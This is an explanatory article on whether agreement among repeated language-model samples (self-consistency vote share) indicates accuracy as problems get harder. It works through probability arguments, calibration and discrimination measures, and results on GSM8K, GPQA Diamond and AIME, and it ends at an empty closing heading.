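# How the link between sample agreement and accuracy changes as problems get harder

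## Repeated sampling, vote share and difficulty

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question many times. Developers and researchers often have it answer ten or forty times and keep the most common final answer. Many also treat the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence, so if nine out of ten agree, they conclude that the answer is probably right. Researchers first tried this on grade-school mathematics, where agreement was a good indicator of accuracy and the answers were easy to check. It is much less clear that agreement still indicates accuracy on problems so hard that nobody at hand can check the answer, which is where people most want a substitute for checking.

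### How sampling and voting work

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same question gets the same answer nearly every time. Above zero, it picks at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. One different word early in a solution can change the steps that follow and the final result. A complete answer drawn at random in this way is called a *sample*.

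In one word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rides between the stops, and the right answer is 25 miles. In an invented set of ten samples, six give the answer 25, two give 40, one gives 45 and one gives 35. The most common answer, 25, is the *plurality answer*. Many papers call it the majority answer, although it can have less than half of the samples, as in a split of four, three, two and one. The fraction of samples that give the plurality answer is the *vote share*, here 6/10 or 0.6. If answer *a* appears *n*ₐ times among *K* samples, the vote share is the largest *n*ₐ divided by *K*.

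Estimating *single-sample accuracy*, the probability that one sample is correct, requires an answer key, but computing a vote share does not. In the example both are 0.6 because the plurality answer is right. If six samples had ended in 40 and only two in 25, the vote share would still be 0.6, but the estimated accuracy would drop to 0.2.

### The assumption behind the vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it "self-consistency". They used chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few examples worked out step by step, then drew samples and took the vote. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A later survey, *LLM Post-Training* (2025), gives the same intuition that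 different valid routes should converge if a problem has a single correct answer.

Using vote share as a sign of accuracy assumes that sound solutions reach the same answer and that unsound solutions reach different ones. The first assumption is close to a matter of logic, but the second is a guess about how models go wrong, and it can fail. A tempting shortcut, or a misconception common in the training data, may lead many samples to the same wrong answer. Errors are *scattered* when wrong samples spread over many answers, which keeps the vote share low. They are *systematic* when wrong samples gather on one answer, which then has a high vote share despite being wrong. How well vote share indicates accuracy on hard problems depends largely on which pattern is more common there.

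The 2022 results fit the first pattern. PaLM-540B, the largest model tested, scored 56.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, voting raised its score from 35.8% to 48.3%. Smaller models gained less. UL2-20B improved by 3 to 6 points on arithmetic, and on a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of four words it scored zero with or without voting, presumably because almost none of its answers were right.

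Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. This made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K (74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count), because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. The model's probability for a solution therefore added very little useful information beyond the agreement between samples.

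The most important finding here takes up one paragraph and one small chart. On GSM8K, the fraction of samples agreeing with the plurality answer was "highly correlated with accuracy", and the team suggested using low agreement as a warning that the model is unsure. Later work has relied on this result a good deal, but it covers only grade-school problems, which models of that time often failed and which any adult can check. Two years later, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reported 95% on GSM8K for its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, without any voting. Treating high agreement as a sign that an answer is correct also goes a step further than the 2022 suggestion, which was only about low agreement as a sign of trouble.

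The same paper offers a reason for optimism about harder problems, arguing that the more deliberate thinking a problem requires, the greater the variety of routes that can reach the answer. That may well be true, but a longer problem also has more places to go wrong, and the argument doesn't settle whether the mistakes will coincide.

### Picking, ranking and calibration

Studies of voting often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model on the same test.

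The simplest question is whether the plurality answer is right, which researchers test by comparing its accuracy with that of a single sample. Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Opus on MATH, a set of competition problems, where a vote over 32 samples raised the score from 61% to 73.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rise was smaller, from 53.3% to 59.5%. These gains show that voting is useful, but a user can't tell from them which answers are right.

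Vote share has good *discrimination* when right plurality answers tend to have higher vote shares than wrong ones. This lets a user abstain on the uncertain questions and answer the rest, which is the practical use that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) points to. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher vote share than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Some studies instead report the Spearman correlation, which ranks the questions by vote share and by correctness and measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the two rankings match.

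AUROC is safer than Spearman correlation for comparing tests of different difficulty, because its maximum doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and the ranking by correctness consists almost entirely of ties because an answer is either right or wrong. If half the answers are right and no two vote shares are equal, the correlation reaches only about 0.87 even when every right answer has a higher vote share than every wrong one. If one answer in five is right, the maximum drops to about 0.69. A lower correlation on a harder test can therefore result solely from having fewer right answers.

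Vote share is *calibrated* if 80% of plurality answers with a vote share of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other value. Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by vote share, take the gap in each bin between the average vote share and the fraction right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

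*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If a model's vote share is 0.6 on every question and its plurality answer is right on 60% of them, the vote share is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Vote share can also separate right from wrong answers perfectly but be poorly calibrated. For example, if every right answer has a vote share of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.9, a user who trusts answers with a vote share of 0.9 will be wrong every time.

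There is no particular reason to expect vote share to be calibrated. It is a coarse count that, with eight samples, can only change in steps of one eighth. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC over calibration measures partly for this reason. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also treats vote share as a score that people use for confidence rather than as a probability, and records it separately from single-sample accuracy and from whether the plurality answer is correct.

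### Hard for people and hard for models

"Harder problems" can also mean two things. *External difficulty* is assigned without reference to the tested model, as in the MATH benchmark, which sorts its problems into five levels. *Model-relative difficulty* is based on how often the tested models fail. A question that a model gets right in 2 samples out of 50 is hard for that model, even if a schoolchild would find it easy.

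*RIDE* (2025) found that the difficulty ratings the Art of Problem Solving community uses for competition problems diverge from the error rates of language models. Its own measure of difficulty applies item response theory to the responses of 35 models. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues more broadly that labels from human judges mostly capture what people find hard.

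Both senses of difficulty have drawbacks. Human labels can miss what makes a question hard for a model. Difficulty measured on the models reflects their failures more closely, but it can mislead when researchers group questions by the tested model's own accuracy, because the same samples then determine both the difficulty and the vote share.

Problems that people cannot check are hard in the external sense, but a given model may solve some of them easily and fail badly on others. A result about questions that a model usually gets wrong therefore does not necessarily apply to questions that people cannot check.

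### GPQA Diamond and AIME

Much of the evidence comes from two tests. One is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), each with four options. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A physicist can work this out from the uncertainty principle, but most other people would have little basis for choosing among the four numbers.

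The set is valuable here because of how its questions were selected. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page by a company that tests models, a question qualified only if expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. The non-experts were experts in other fields who, according to Anthropic, spent more than 30 minutes per problem with full internet access. If such a person receives a model's answer with a vote share of 0.9, they have little means of checking it and must decide whether to trust the agreement. But researchers can score the answer against the experts' key, except on the few questions where the key itself may be wrong.

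GPQA Diamond is only a proxy for problems that no one can solve, because its selection rule allowed only questions that experts could answer.

It also shows how much the two senses of difficulty can differ, since the questions are still as hard for non-experts as before but most are now easy for the strongest models. In early 2024 Claude 3 Opus got about half of them right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top.

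AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Participants have to qualify through an earlier contest, and in recent years the typical participant has solved five or six questions. Someone with good mathematical training can follow and check a written solution, which most readers of GPQA Diamond can't do for its questions.

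The answer formats matter as much as the subjects. With four options, at least three of ten samples must give the same letter, even if the model picks at random. If all ten are wrong, at least four must match, because only three letters are wrong. On AIME, two random guesses match about once in a thousand tries, so wrong answers can be spread over many values, and a vote share of 0.6 is much harder to reach by chance.

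This may partly explain an odd pattern in Del and colleagues' results. They tested three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and computed the AUROC of vote share over eight samples. It averaged 0.75 on GPQA Diamond and 0.90 on 60 AIME problems, though the AIME figure has a wide margin of error because the set is so small. On GSM8K, by far the easiest of the three for people, it was only 0.71. Del and colleagues attribute the generally better results in mathematics to the models' training, which concentrates on mathematical problems with checkable answers. That would not explain the low figure for GSM8K, which is also mathematics. Subject, answer format and difficulty all change from one benchmark to the next, so isolating the effect of difficulty requires questions of the same kind, sorted from easy to hard.

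## What the arithmetic of voting predicts for harder problems

Part of how vote share changes on harder problems follows from probability alone. The only input to the calculation is the probability that a model gives each possible answer to a question. The calculation shows which features of a model's errors matter, but not how real models err.

### The correct answer and its strongest rival

For one question, let *p* be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer, and let *q* be the probability that it gives the *strongest wrong answer*, the incorrect answer the model gives most often. Samples are independent and come from the same distribution, so each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as the number of samples *K* grows. With enough samples, the vote is right if *p* is greater than *q* and wrong if *q* is greater than *p*. *Extending Test-Time Scaling*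 (2025) proves this and adds that if *p* and *q* are equal, the vote becomes equally likely to pick either answer.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with *p* well below one half, because *p* only has to exceed *q*. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a correct answer that appears in 20% of samples and still wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. With only two possible answers, *q* is 1 − *p*, so *p* has to exceed one half. This is the case in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, where jurors choose between two verdicts. Adding jurors helps if each is right more than half the time and hurts if each is right less than half the time.

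This happens often in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, to each of 500 problems from MATH. The most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, but more than half of the solutions were right on only 20%. So on more than half of the problems where the most common answer was right, most solutions were wrong.

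The gap between the two most likely answers determines how many samples the vote needs. If that gap is *γ* and the model can give *m* different answers, the vote returns the most likely one with probability at least

1 − (*m* − 1) · e^(−*Kγ*²/2),

according to a proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). Because the gap enters as a square, halving it means that the same guarantee takes four times as many samples. The formula applies equally when the most likely answer is wrong. For that case, *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that the chance of a right vote is below e^(−*K*(√*q* − √*p*)²), so it shrinks exponentially as samples are added.

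These predictions assume that the samples for a given question are independent. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five sampling sessions on the same problems, and the model's success rate on each problem varied little more between sessions than chance would produce. When a vote over one model's samples fails, it is probably because the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, and drawing more samples won't change that.

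### Four questions

Four invented questions show how little we can learn from *p* without *q*. The model is right 30% of the time on questions A and B, and 2% of the time on C and D.

| Question | *p* | Wrong answers | Vote with very many samples | Vote share approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 14 answers at 0.05 each | right | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | one at 0.45, the rest scattered | wrong | 0.45 |
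| C | 0.02 | 98 answers at 0.01 each | right | 0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | one at 0.9, the rest scattered | wrong | 0.9 |

On question A, the correct answer is six times as likely as any other, so it nearly always wins a vote among 40 samples. But it gets only about 0.3 of the votes, so a user who accepts only answers with high agreement would reject it.

Question B has the same *p* as question A, but here voting lowers accuracy instead of raising it. One sample is right 30% of the time, while a vote over 40 samples is right only about 14% of the time. The vote share of 0.45 is low enough to make a careful user hesitate, but it is still higher than the share on question A, so anyone ranking the two answers by agreement would put the wrong answer first.

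On question C, a large enough vote would pick the correct answer, but a vote of 40 samples does so only about one time in twenty. There is a 45% chance that the correct answer does not appear at all, and the winner is usually some answer that happened to come up two or three times. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for separating the top two answers, which is that the gap between them must be larger than two standard errors of one plus two standard errors of the other. By that rule, 64 samples can identify a leading answer only if its probability is above about 0.06, and distinguishing an answer with probability 0.02 from one with probability 0.01 takes about 2,300 samples. Two or three matches out of 40 is very weak agreement, which is a clear warning that the result is unreliable.

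On question D, nine samples in ten agree on a wrong answer, so the level of agreement can't distinguish it from an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time.

Vote share approaches the larger of *p* and *q*, so it measures how concentrated the answers are, whether or not they are correct. As problems get harder, the correct answer loses probability. If that probability spreads over many wrong answers, vote share falls and remains a useful warning. If it all goes to one rival, vote share falls to 0.5, where the two answers are equally likely, and then rises again, so the hardest questions would show as much agreement as the easiest. Research on long tasks similarly distinguishes the bias of errors from their variance.

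### When the same vote share means less

Even if errors keep the same pattern, a given vote share can become less trustworthy on harder problems because fewer answers are right. Suppose that 80% of right plurality answers and only 20% of wrong ones have a vote share of at least 0.8, both in an easy *stratum* (a group of questions of similar difficulty) and in a hard one.

In the easy stratum, 90% of plurality answers are right. Out of 1,000 questions, that gives 900 right answers, 720 of them with a high vote share, and 100 wrong answers, 20 of them with a high share. So 720 of the 740 answers with a high share are right, or about 97%.

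In the hard stratum, 200 of 1,000 answers (20%) are right. Of those 200, 160 have a high vote share, but so do 160 of the 800 wrong answers. An answer with a high vote share is therefore right only 50% of the time.

This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds. A right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to have a high vote share (80% against 20%), so a high share multiplies the odds of being right by four. The odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1 in the easy stratum and from 1:4 to 1:1 in the hard one. If only 5% of plurality answers were right, a high share would raise the chance of being right to just 17%.

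Calibration has failed, because the same vote share goes with 97% accuracy in the easy stratum and 50% in the hard one. Discrimination hasn't changed, since the AUROC is 0.8 in both strata when vote share is recorded only as high or low. Vote share is still useful for sorting answers to the hard questions, where high-share answers are right half of the time and low-share answers only about 6% of the time. But a user who learned on easy questions to trust a share of 0.8 would be badly misled on hard ones. Even low-share answers in the easy stratum, at 69% accuracy, are right more often than high-share answers in the hard one.

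To correct for this, a user needs to know roughly what fraction of plurality answers is right at the new difficulty. A small sample of problems with known answers will give that fraction, but no such sample exists for problems that nobody can check.

Discrimination itself disappears only if the vote shares of right and wrong answers have the same distribution. In the example, this would happen if wrong answers also reached a share of 0.8 in 80% of cases. An answer in the hard stratum would then have a 20% chance of being right whatever its vote share. Harder problems could cause this in two ways. Errors may become more systematic, which raises the shares of wrong answers, and right answers may win by less, which lowers the shares of right answers. If both changes go far enough, wrong answers end up with higher shares than right ones, as in Questions A and B, and the AUROC drops below 0.5.

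An average over a mixed test can hide the loss. Suppose that 80% of answers in the easy stratum and 20% in the hard stratum have a high vote share, and that these rates are the same for right and wrong answers. Vote share then can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either stratum, so its AUROC is 0.5. But if a researcher pools 1,000 questions from each stratum, 69% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones have a high share. The AUROC rises to 0.71 only because high vote shares are more common on easy questions, which are also answered correctly more often. A good overall figure is therefore weak evidence about the hardest questions, and researchers have to compute discrimination for each stratum separately.

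### The trap in sorting by the model's own failures

How researchers form those strata can produce the result they are looking for. Suppose they draw ten samples per question and call a question hard if at most two are correct. On a hard question, a correct plurality answer can then have a vote share of at most 0.2, while a wrong one can have a share of up to 1. A higher vote share will therefore seem to indicate a wrong answer on hard questions, and much of that effect follows from the definition of "hard".

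Chance adds to the effect. A question that the model gets right half of the time still produces two or fewer correct samples out of ten about 5% of the time. That unlucky draw puts the question in the hard group and also makes the wrong answers look more common than they are.

Grouping questions by external difficulty, such as exam level or human success rates, avoids this problem. The model may do well or badly on a question that people find hard, so a high vote share there can belong to a right answer or a wrong one. The drawback is the mismatch that *RIDE* found between external difficulty and difficulty for the model.

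Researchers can also call a question hard if other models fail it. The tested model can still succeed on such a question, but it is more likely to fail because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors were so strongly correlated that their nine votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

A third remedy is to use held-out samples. For instance, one can draw twenty samples per question, sort the questions by the first ten, and compute vote share from the second ten. This removes the part of the problem that comes from chance. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows how large that part can be in a related calculation, which used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question in GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 46.1% when the same samples were used for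 choosing and scoring, and 43.9% when half were used for each.

Held-out samples solve only part of the problem. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is only 5%, that chance is the same for the second ten samples as for the first, so strong agreement will still almost always be on a wrong answer.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The best-known work on voting and difficulty, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), examines how accuracy changes with the number of votes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered college mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and the most common answer to each question became the final answer. As the number of votes increased, accuracy first rose and then fell.

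They explained this by a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose that there are only two possible answers and that a fraction *α* of the questions is easy, with a probability *p*₁ above one half that a sample is correct. The other questions are hard, with a probability *p*₂ below one half. For an odd number of votes *K*, the expected accuracy is

*F*(*K*) = *α* · *M*(*p*₁, *K*) + (1 − *α*) · *M*(*p*₂, *K*),

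where *M*(*p*, *K*) is the probability that more than half of *K* samples are correct. It is the sum of C(*K*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*K*−*j*) over every *j* greater than *K*/2, where C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* samples out of *K*. More votes push *M* towards 1 on the easy questions and towards 0 on the hard ones.

One of the mixtures that they simulated has 60% easy questions, with *p*₁ = 0.85 and *p*₂ = 0.4. The formula gives these accuracies:

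| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

As votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and soon has little room left to improve, while accuracy on the hard ones falls more slowly and for longer. Overall accuracy peaks at five votes, which was also the best number in the simulation. By 21 votes, it is no better than with a single sample.

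A revised version, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), allows for more than two answers and reports curves that change direction on four multiple-choice tests, including GPQA Diamond. Another of the four, AVeriTeC, consists of claims to check against evidence. GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict in 67% of samples on an easy claim. On a hard one, it gave the correct verdict in 34% and a particular wrong verdict in 56%. With many votes, the hard claim is certain to be judged wrongly, yet the winning verdict's vote share settles at 56%, not far below the 67% for the easy claim.

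These results are weaker evidence about difficulty than they may seem, because both versions of the paper use model-relative difficulty. In the first version, a question is hard if the model is right on at most half of its samples, which is true of 58% of the mathematics questions. In the revised version, a question is hard if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, and Chen and colleagues class 47% of a set of high-school physics questions as difficult under that definition. A vote with enough samples gets all such questions wrong by definition. The empirical finding is that ordinary tests contain many easy and many hard questions, and that in some tests the mixture makes average accuracy fall.

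A mixture of easier and harder questions does not always make average accuracy fall as votes are added. Bahuguna found that GPQA Diamond is strongly mixed for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy varies far more from question to question than it would if all were equally hard. Yet on the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside for testing, average accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point between 1 and 64 votes. Gains on some questions can almost exactly cancel losses on others, so the average can stay flat even when voting changes individual answers.

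## Small models on graduate science questions

Voting lowers accuracy on any question where a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Bahuguna measured how often this happens on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Neither model uses the extended reasoning of newer models. Each answered every question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

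Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and held out the other 151. Before analysing the held-out questions, he pre-registered four predictions by recording them with their thresholds for passing or failing. All four passed.

### Why most questions lose and the average still rises

For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64 samples. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, yet it raised average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

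Both results can hold because the losses are more common but smaller. In an invented test of ten questions, suppose the model is right in 20% of samples on six questions and gives one particular wrong answer more often. A vote over many samples gets all six wrong, so each loses 20 points. On the other four, the model is right in 55% of samples and the vote gets them all right, so each gains 45 points. Voting lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises average accuracy from 34% to 40%.

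The test format limits losses more than gains. If a wrong answer wins the vote, the right one must have had less than half of the samples, so accuracy on that question can't fall by more than 50 points. If the right answer wins among four options, it may have had only slightly more than a quarter of the samples, so accuracy can rise by nearly 75 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

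The rise in average accuracy is less reliable than it looks, because a change of three or four points on a test of this size depends heavily on which questions are included. Qwen's accuracy stayed flat on the 151 held-out questions, so its whole gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which happened to be easier. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.252 to 0.305 on the held-out questions, but the overall averages imply that it gained nothing on the exploratory ones.

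### What the harm rate measures

The claim that "voting harms most hard questions" mostly restates how often the plurality answer is wrong. A vote over 64 samples uses all or nearly all of the samples Bahuguna had for a question, so its accuracy on that question is either 1 or 0, apart from ties and a few close calls. When the plurality answer is wrong, voting reduces accuracy to 0, which counts as harm unless single-sample accuracy was already 0.

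The counts support this. Qwen's plurality answer was wrong on 125 of the 198 questions (63%), and voting harmed accuracy on 112. Llama's was wrong on 136 (69%), and voting harmed accuracy on 130. Most of the small gap between each model's two counts probably comes from questions the model never got right. In a later set of samples, Qwen gave only wrong answers to 10 questions.

One pre-registered prediction was that voting would harm at least 33% of the held-out questions. The actual rates were 60.3% and 65.6%, but the prediction could hardly have failed for models that get only about a third of the questions right. The result is therefore not very informative, even though pre-registration prevented researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

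The breakdown by subject also mainly reflects where Qwen's answers were wrong. Its harm rate was 66.7% in chemistry, 50.0% in physics and 36.8% in biology (only 19 questions). If a model's plurality answer is right on 96% of the questions, its harm rate can't be above 4%, whatever pattern its errors follow.

The harm rate also depends on the answer format, so rates from multiple-choice and open-answer tests are not comparable. With four options, even a weak model sometimes picks the right letter, so nearly every wrong vote discards some correct samples. This is less common with open answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three reasoning models 150 competition mathematics questions and took a vote over 16 samples. The vote was wrong in about 22% of cases, but the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of those. By Bahuguna's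 measure, voting would have harmed only about 9% of cases, because the other wrong votes had no correct sample to discard.

For someone using one of these models, the average matters more than the harm rate. A user who can't tell which questions voting will harm can vote on all of them and do about as well as without voting, or slightly better. Doing better requires a sign of which plurality answers are wrong, and vote share is the obvious candidate.

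### Accuracy at each level of agreement

Bahuguna sorted the questions into three bins by vote share. With four options, the lowest possible share is 0.25.

| Vote share | Qwen: plurality answer right | Llama: plurality answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | 19 of 56 (33.9%) | 24 of 79 (30.4%) |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | 23 of 83 (27.7%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) |
| 0.75 to 1 | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 10 of 35 (28.6%) |

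Both models are poorly calibrated. When at least three quarters of a model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about half the time for Qwen and less than a third of the time for Llama.

Discrimination is harder to judge because the bins are small. For Qwen, accuracy in the top bin was 22 points higher than in the other two combined (95% confidence interval about 7 to 37 points). If vote share were unrelated to accuracy, differences this large among the three bins would occur only about 1% of the time. So Qwen's vote share does carry some information about accuracy, but the bins are too small to show how much. The dip in the middle bin could easily be due to chance.

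For Llama, there is no detectable difference in accuracy between the agreement bins. Differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance more than four times in five. Bahuguna stresses that Llama's highest bin was less accurate than its lowest, but one more right answer among the 35 would have reversed that order. The data are also too few to show that agreement is useless for Llama, because they are consistent with the highest bin being anywhere from about 16 points more accurate than the lowest to 20 points less accurate.

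The counts also give a rough AUROC of about 0.58 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, if we treat all questions in a bin as tied. Finer bins might raise these figures a little. The reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested averaged 0.75 on the same benchmark, so the weak signal here may be due as much to the models as to the questions.

Even for Qwen, agreement is of limited use as a signal of accuracy. About 42% of its right answers had a vote share of at least 0.75, against 22% of its wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule high agreement nearly doubles the odds that an answer is right. But Qwen got 73 questions right and 125 wrong, so doubling the odds only makes them roughly even. Accepting only the high-agreement answers would keep 59 of the 198, and 28 of those would be wrong.

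Because GPQA's difficulty is external, these figures at least avoid the trap of sorting questions by the tested model's own failures.

### Stopping when early samples agree

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often use agreement to decide when to stop. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that draws samples one at a time and checks after each one how likely the most common answer is to stay the most common. Sampling stops once that probability passes 95%, or at a maximum, which was 40 samples for most tasks.

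The check uses only the vote counts for the top two answers. It treats each of these votes as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and initially assumes that every bias is equally likely. After three votes to none, the probability that the coin favours the leading answer is 93.75%, so sampling continues. After four to none, it is 96.9%, so sampling stops. If the other answer has one vote, the leader needs six for sampling to stop.

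Aggarwal and colleagues found that this cut the average number of samples from 40 to 13.8 on three sets of fairly easy mathematics problems, while accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%. The savings were similar on commonsense and symbolic puzzles.

The rule can't be expected to raise accuracy, because it only predicts which answer will win the full vote. If it predicts correctly, it returns the same answer as the full vote, whether or not that answer is right. *Best-of-∞* (2025) proves that a similar rule, given enough samples, almost certainly returns the answer the model gives most often. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two newer rules with the same limit. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority and the other that it is the most common answer, but neither certifies that it is correct. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, the first four samples will all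 be that answer about two times in three, and the rule will stop and return it.

Bahuguna tested a simple early-stopping rule on GPQA Diamond. The rule draws eight samples and returns their plurality answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it takes a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost the same as always using the full vote (0.369 and 0.313). It used 63% as many samples as the full vote for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. He also tried 22 combinations of the number of early samples and the required agreement, and none did meaningfully better than the full vote.

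Using the answer key to choose the number of votes for each question, as in the calculation described earlier, brings Qwen's accuracy to 0.439 even on held-out samples, a large potential gain. The stopping rule achieves none of this gain beyond what plain voting already does. If six of eight samples agree, 56 more will rarely change the winner, and otherwise the rule takes the full vote anyway. To beat the full vote, the rule would have to reject the plurality answer on questions where it is wrong, but it has no way to identify those questions.

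Drawing more samples to check a vote has a similar problem. Ma and Zhang drew eight extra samples from the same model and changed the answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and it never happened when they required seven or eight to agree. When the original vote was wrong, the extra samples most often failed to agree on any answer. This suggests that many errors on their open-answer mathematics problems were scattered across different answers, whereas about a quarter of Qwen's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond had a vote share of at least 0.75.

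Ma and Zhang got better results when they had the models write programs for the same problems and ran them. Replacing the voted answer only when six of eight programs agreed on a different one corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong.

### Whether the model's certainty picks out the right sample

Vote counting treats every sample equally. If a model's confidence were higher for correct answers, a developer could weight samples by confidence and select correct answers that only a minority of samples gave.

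Bahuguna tested this at the point where Qwen writes its final letter. For each sample, he calculated a margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the chosen letter and that of the most likely alternative. A margin of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to one. If Qwen's uncertainty appeared at this point, samples whose answers differ from the plurality answer should have smaller margins.

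Dissenting samples had margins nearly as large as the rest. On 69 questions held out of the earlier analysis, the typical dissenting sample had a margin of at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one, and at least three quarters had margins above 10. Qwen may pick B in forty samples and C in twenty, and in each sample it assigns nearly all the probability to the letter it is about to write.

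The margin is weakly related to which questions Qwen gets right. Over all questions together, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10, a larger difference than chance would explain. But a weighted vote compares samples of the same question, and Bahuguna found no usable difference when he made that comparison on the 186 questions with both right and wrong samples. Correct samples had large margins slightly less often than wrong ones, by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −5.0 to +2.1.

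*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* explains how a confidence measure can distinguish easy questions from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and every answer gets a confidence of 0.95 if the question is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for all samples of a question, so weighting the votes by it can't change which answer wins.

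Qwen probably got this result because its written solution settles the choice before the answer letter appears. Bahuguna presents this as an inference because he measured certainty only at the end. If he is right, the important differences between samples arise earlier, in the line of reasoning each one happens to follow.

Other measures of certainty do somewhat better, at least on other benchmarks. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* used four mostly easier benchmarks and paired right and wrong sampled answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher confidence in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the method. The best method asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Weighting votes by this probability improved accuracy by about 1% in relative terms with ten samples.

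*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reasoning instead of the final letter. The researchers cut off each solution after three quarters of its length, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B repeated its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was correct and 22% when it was wrong. Measures based on token probabilities were often close to chance on the harder sets.

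This is encouraging for hard questions, but the gap is an average over questions where the model gave at least one right and one wrong sample, so it leaves out questions on which every sample is wrong. A wrong answer that the model strongly favours may also survive the rewriting more often than the average wrong answer. Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models, and nobody has shown that the method works for models like Qwen2.5-7B.

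### Limits, and what remains unexplained

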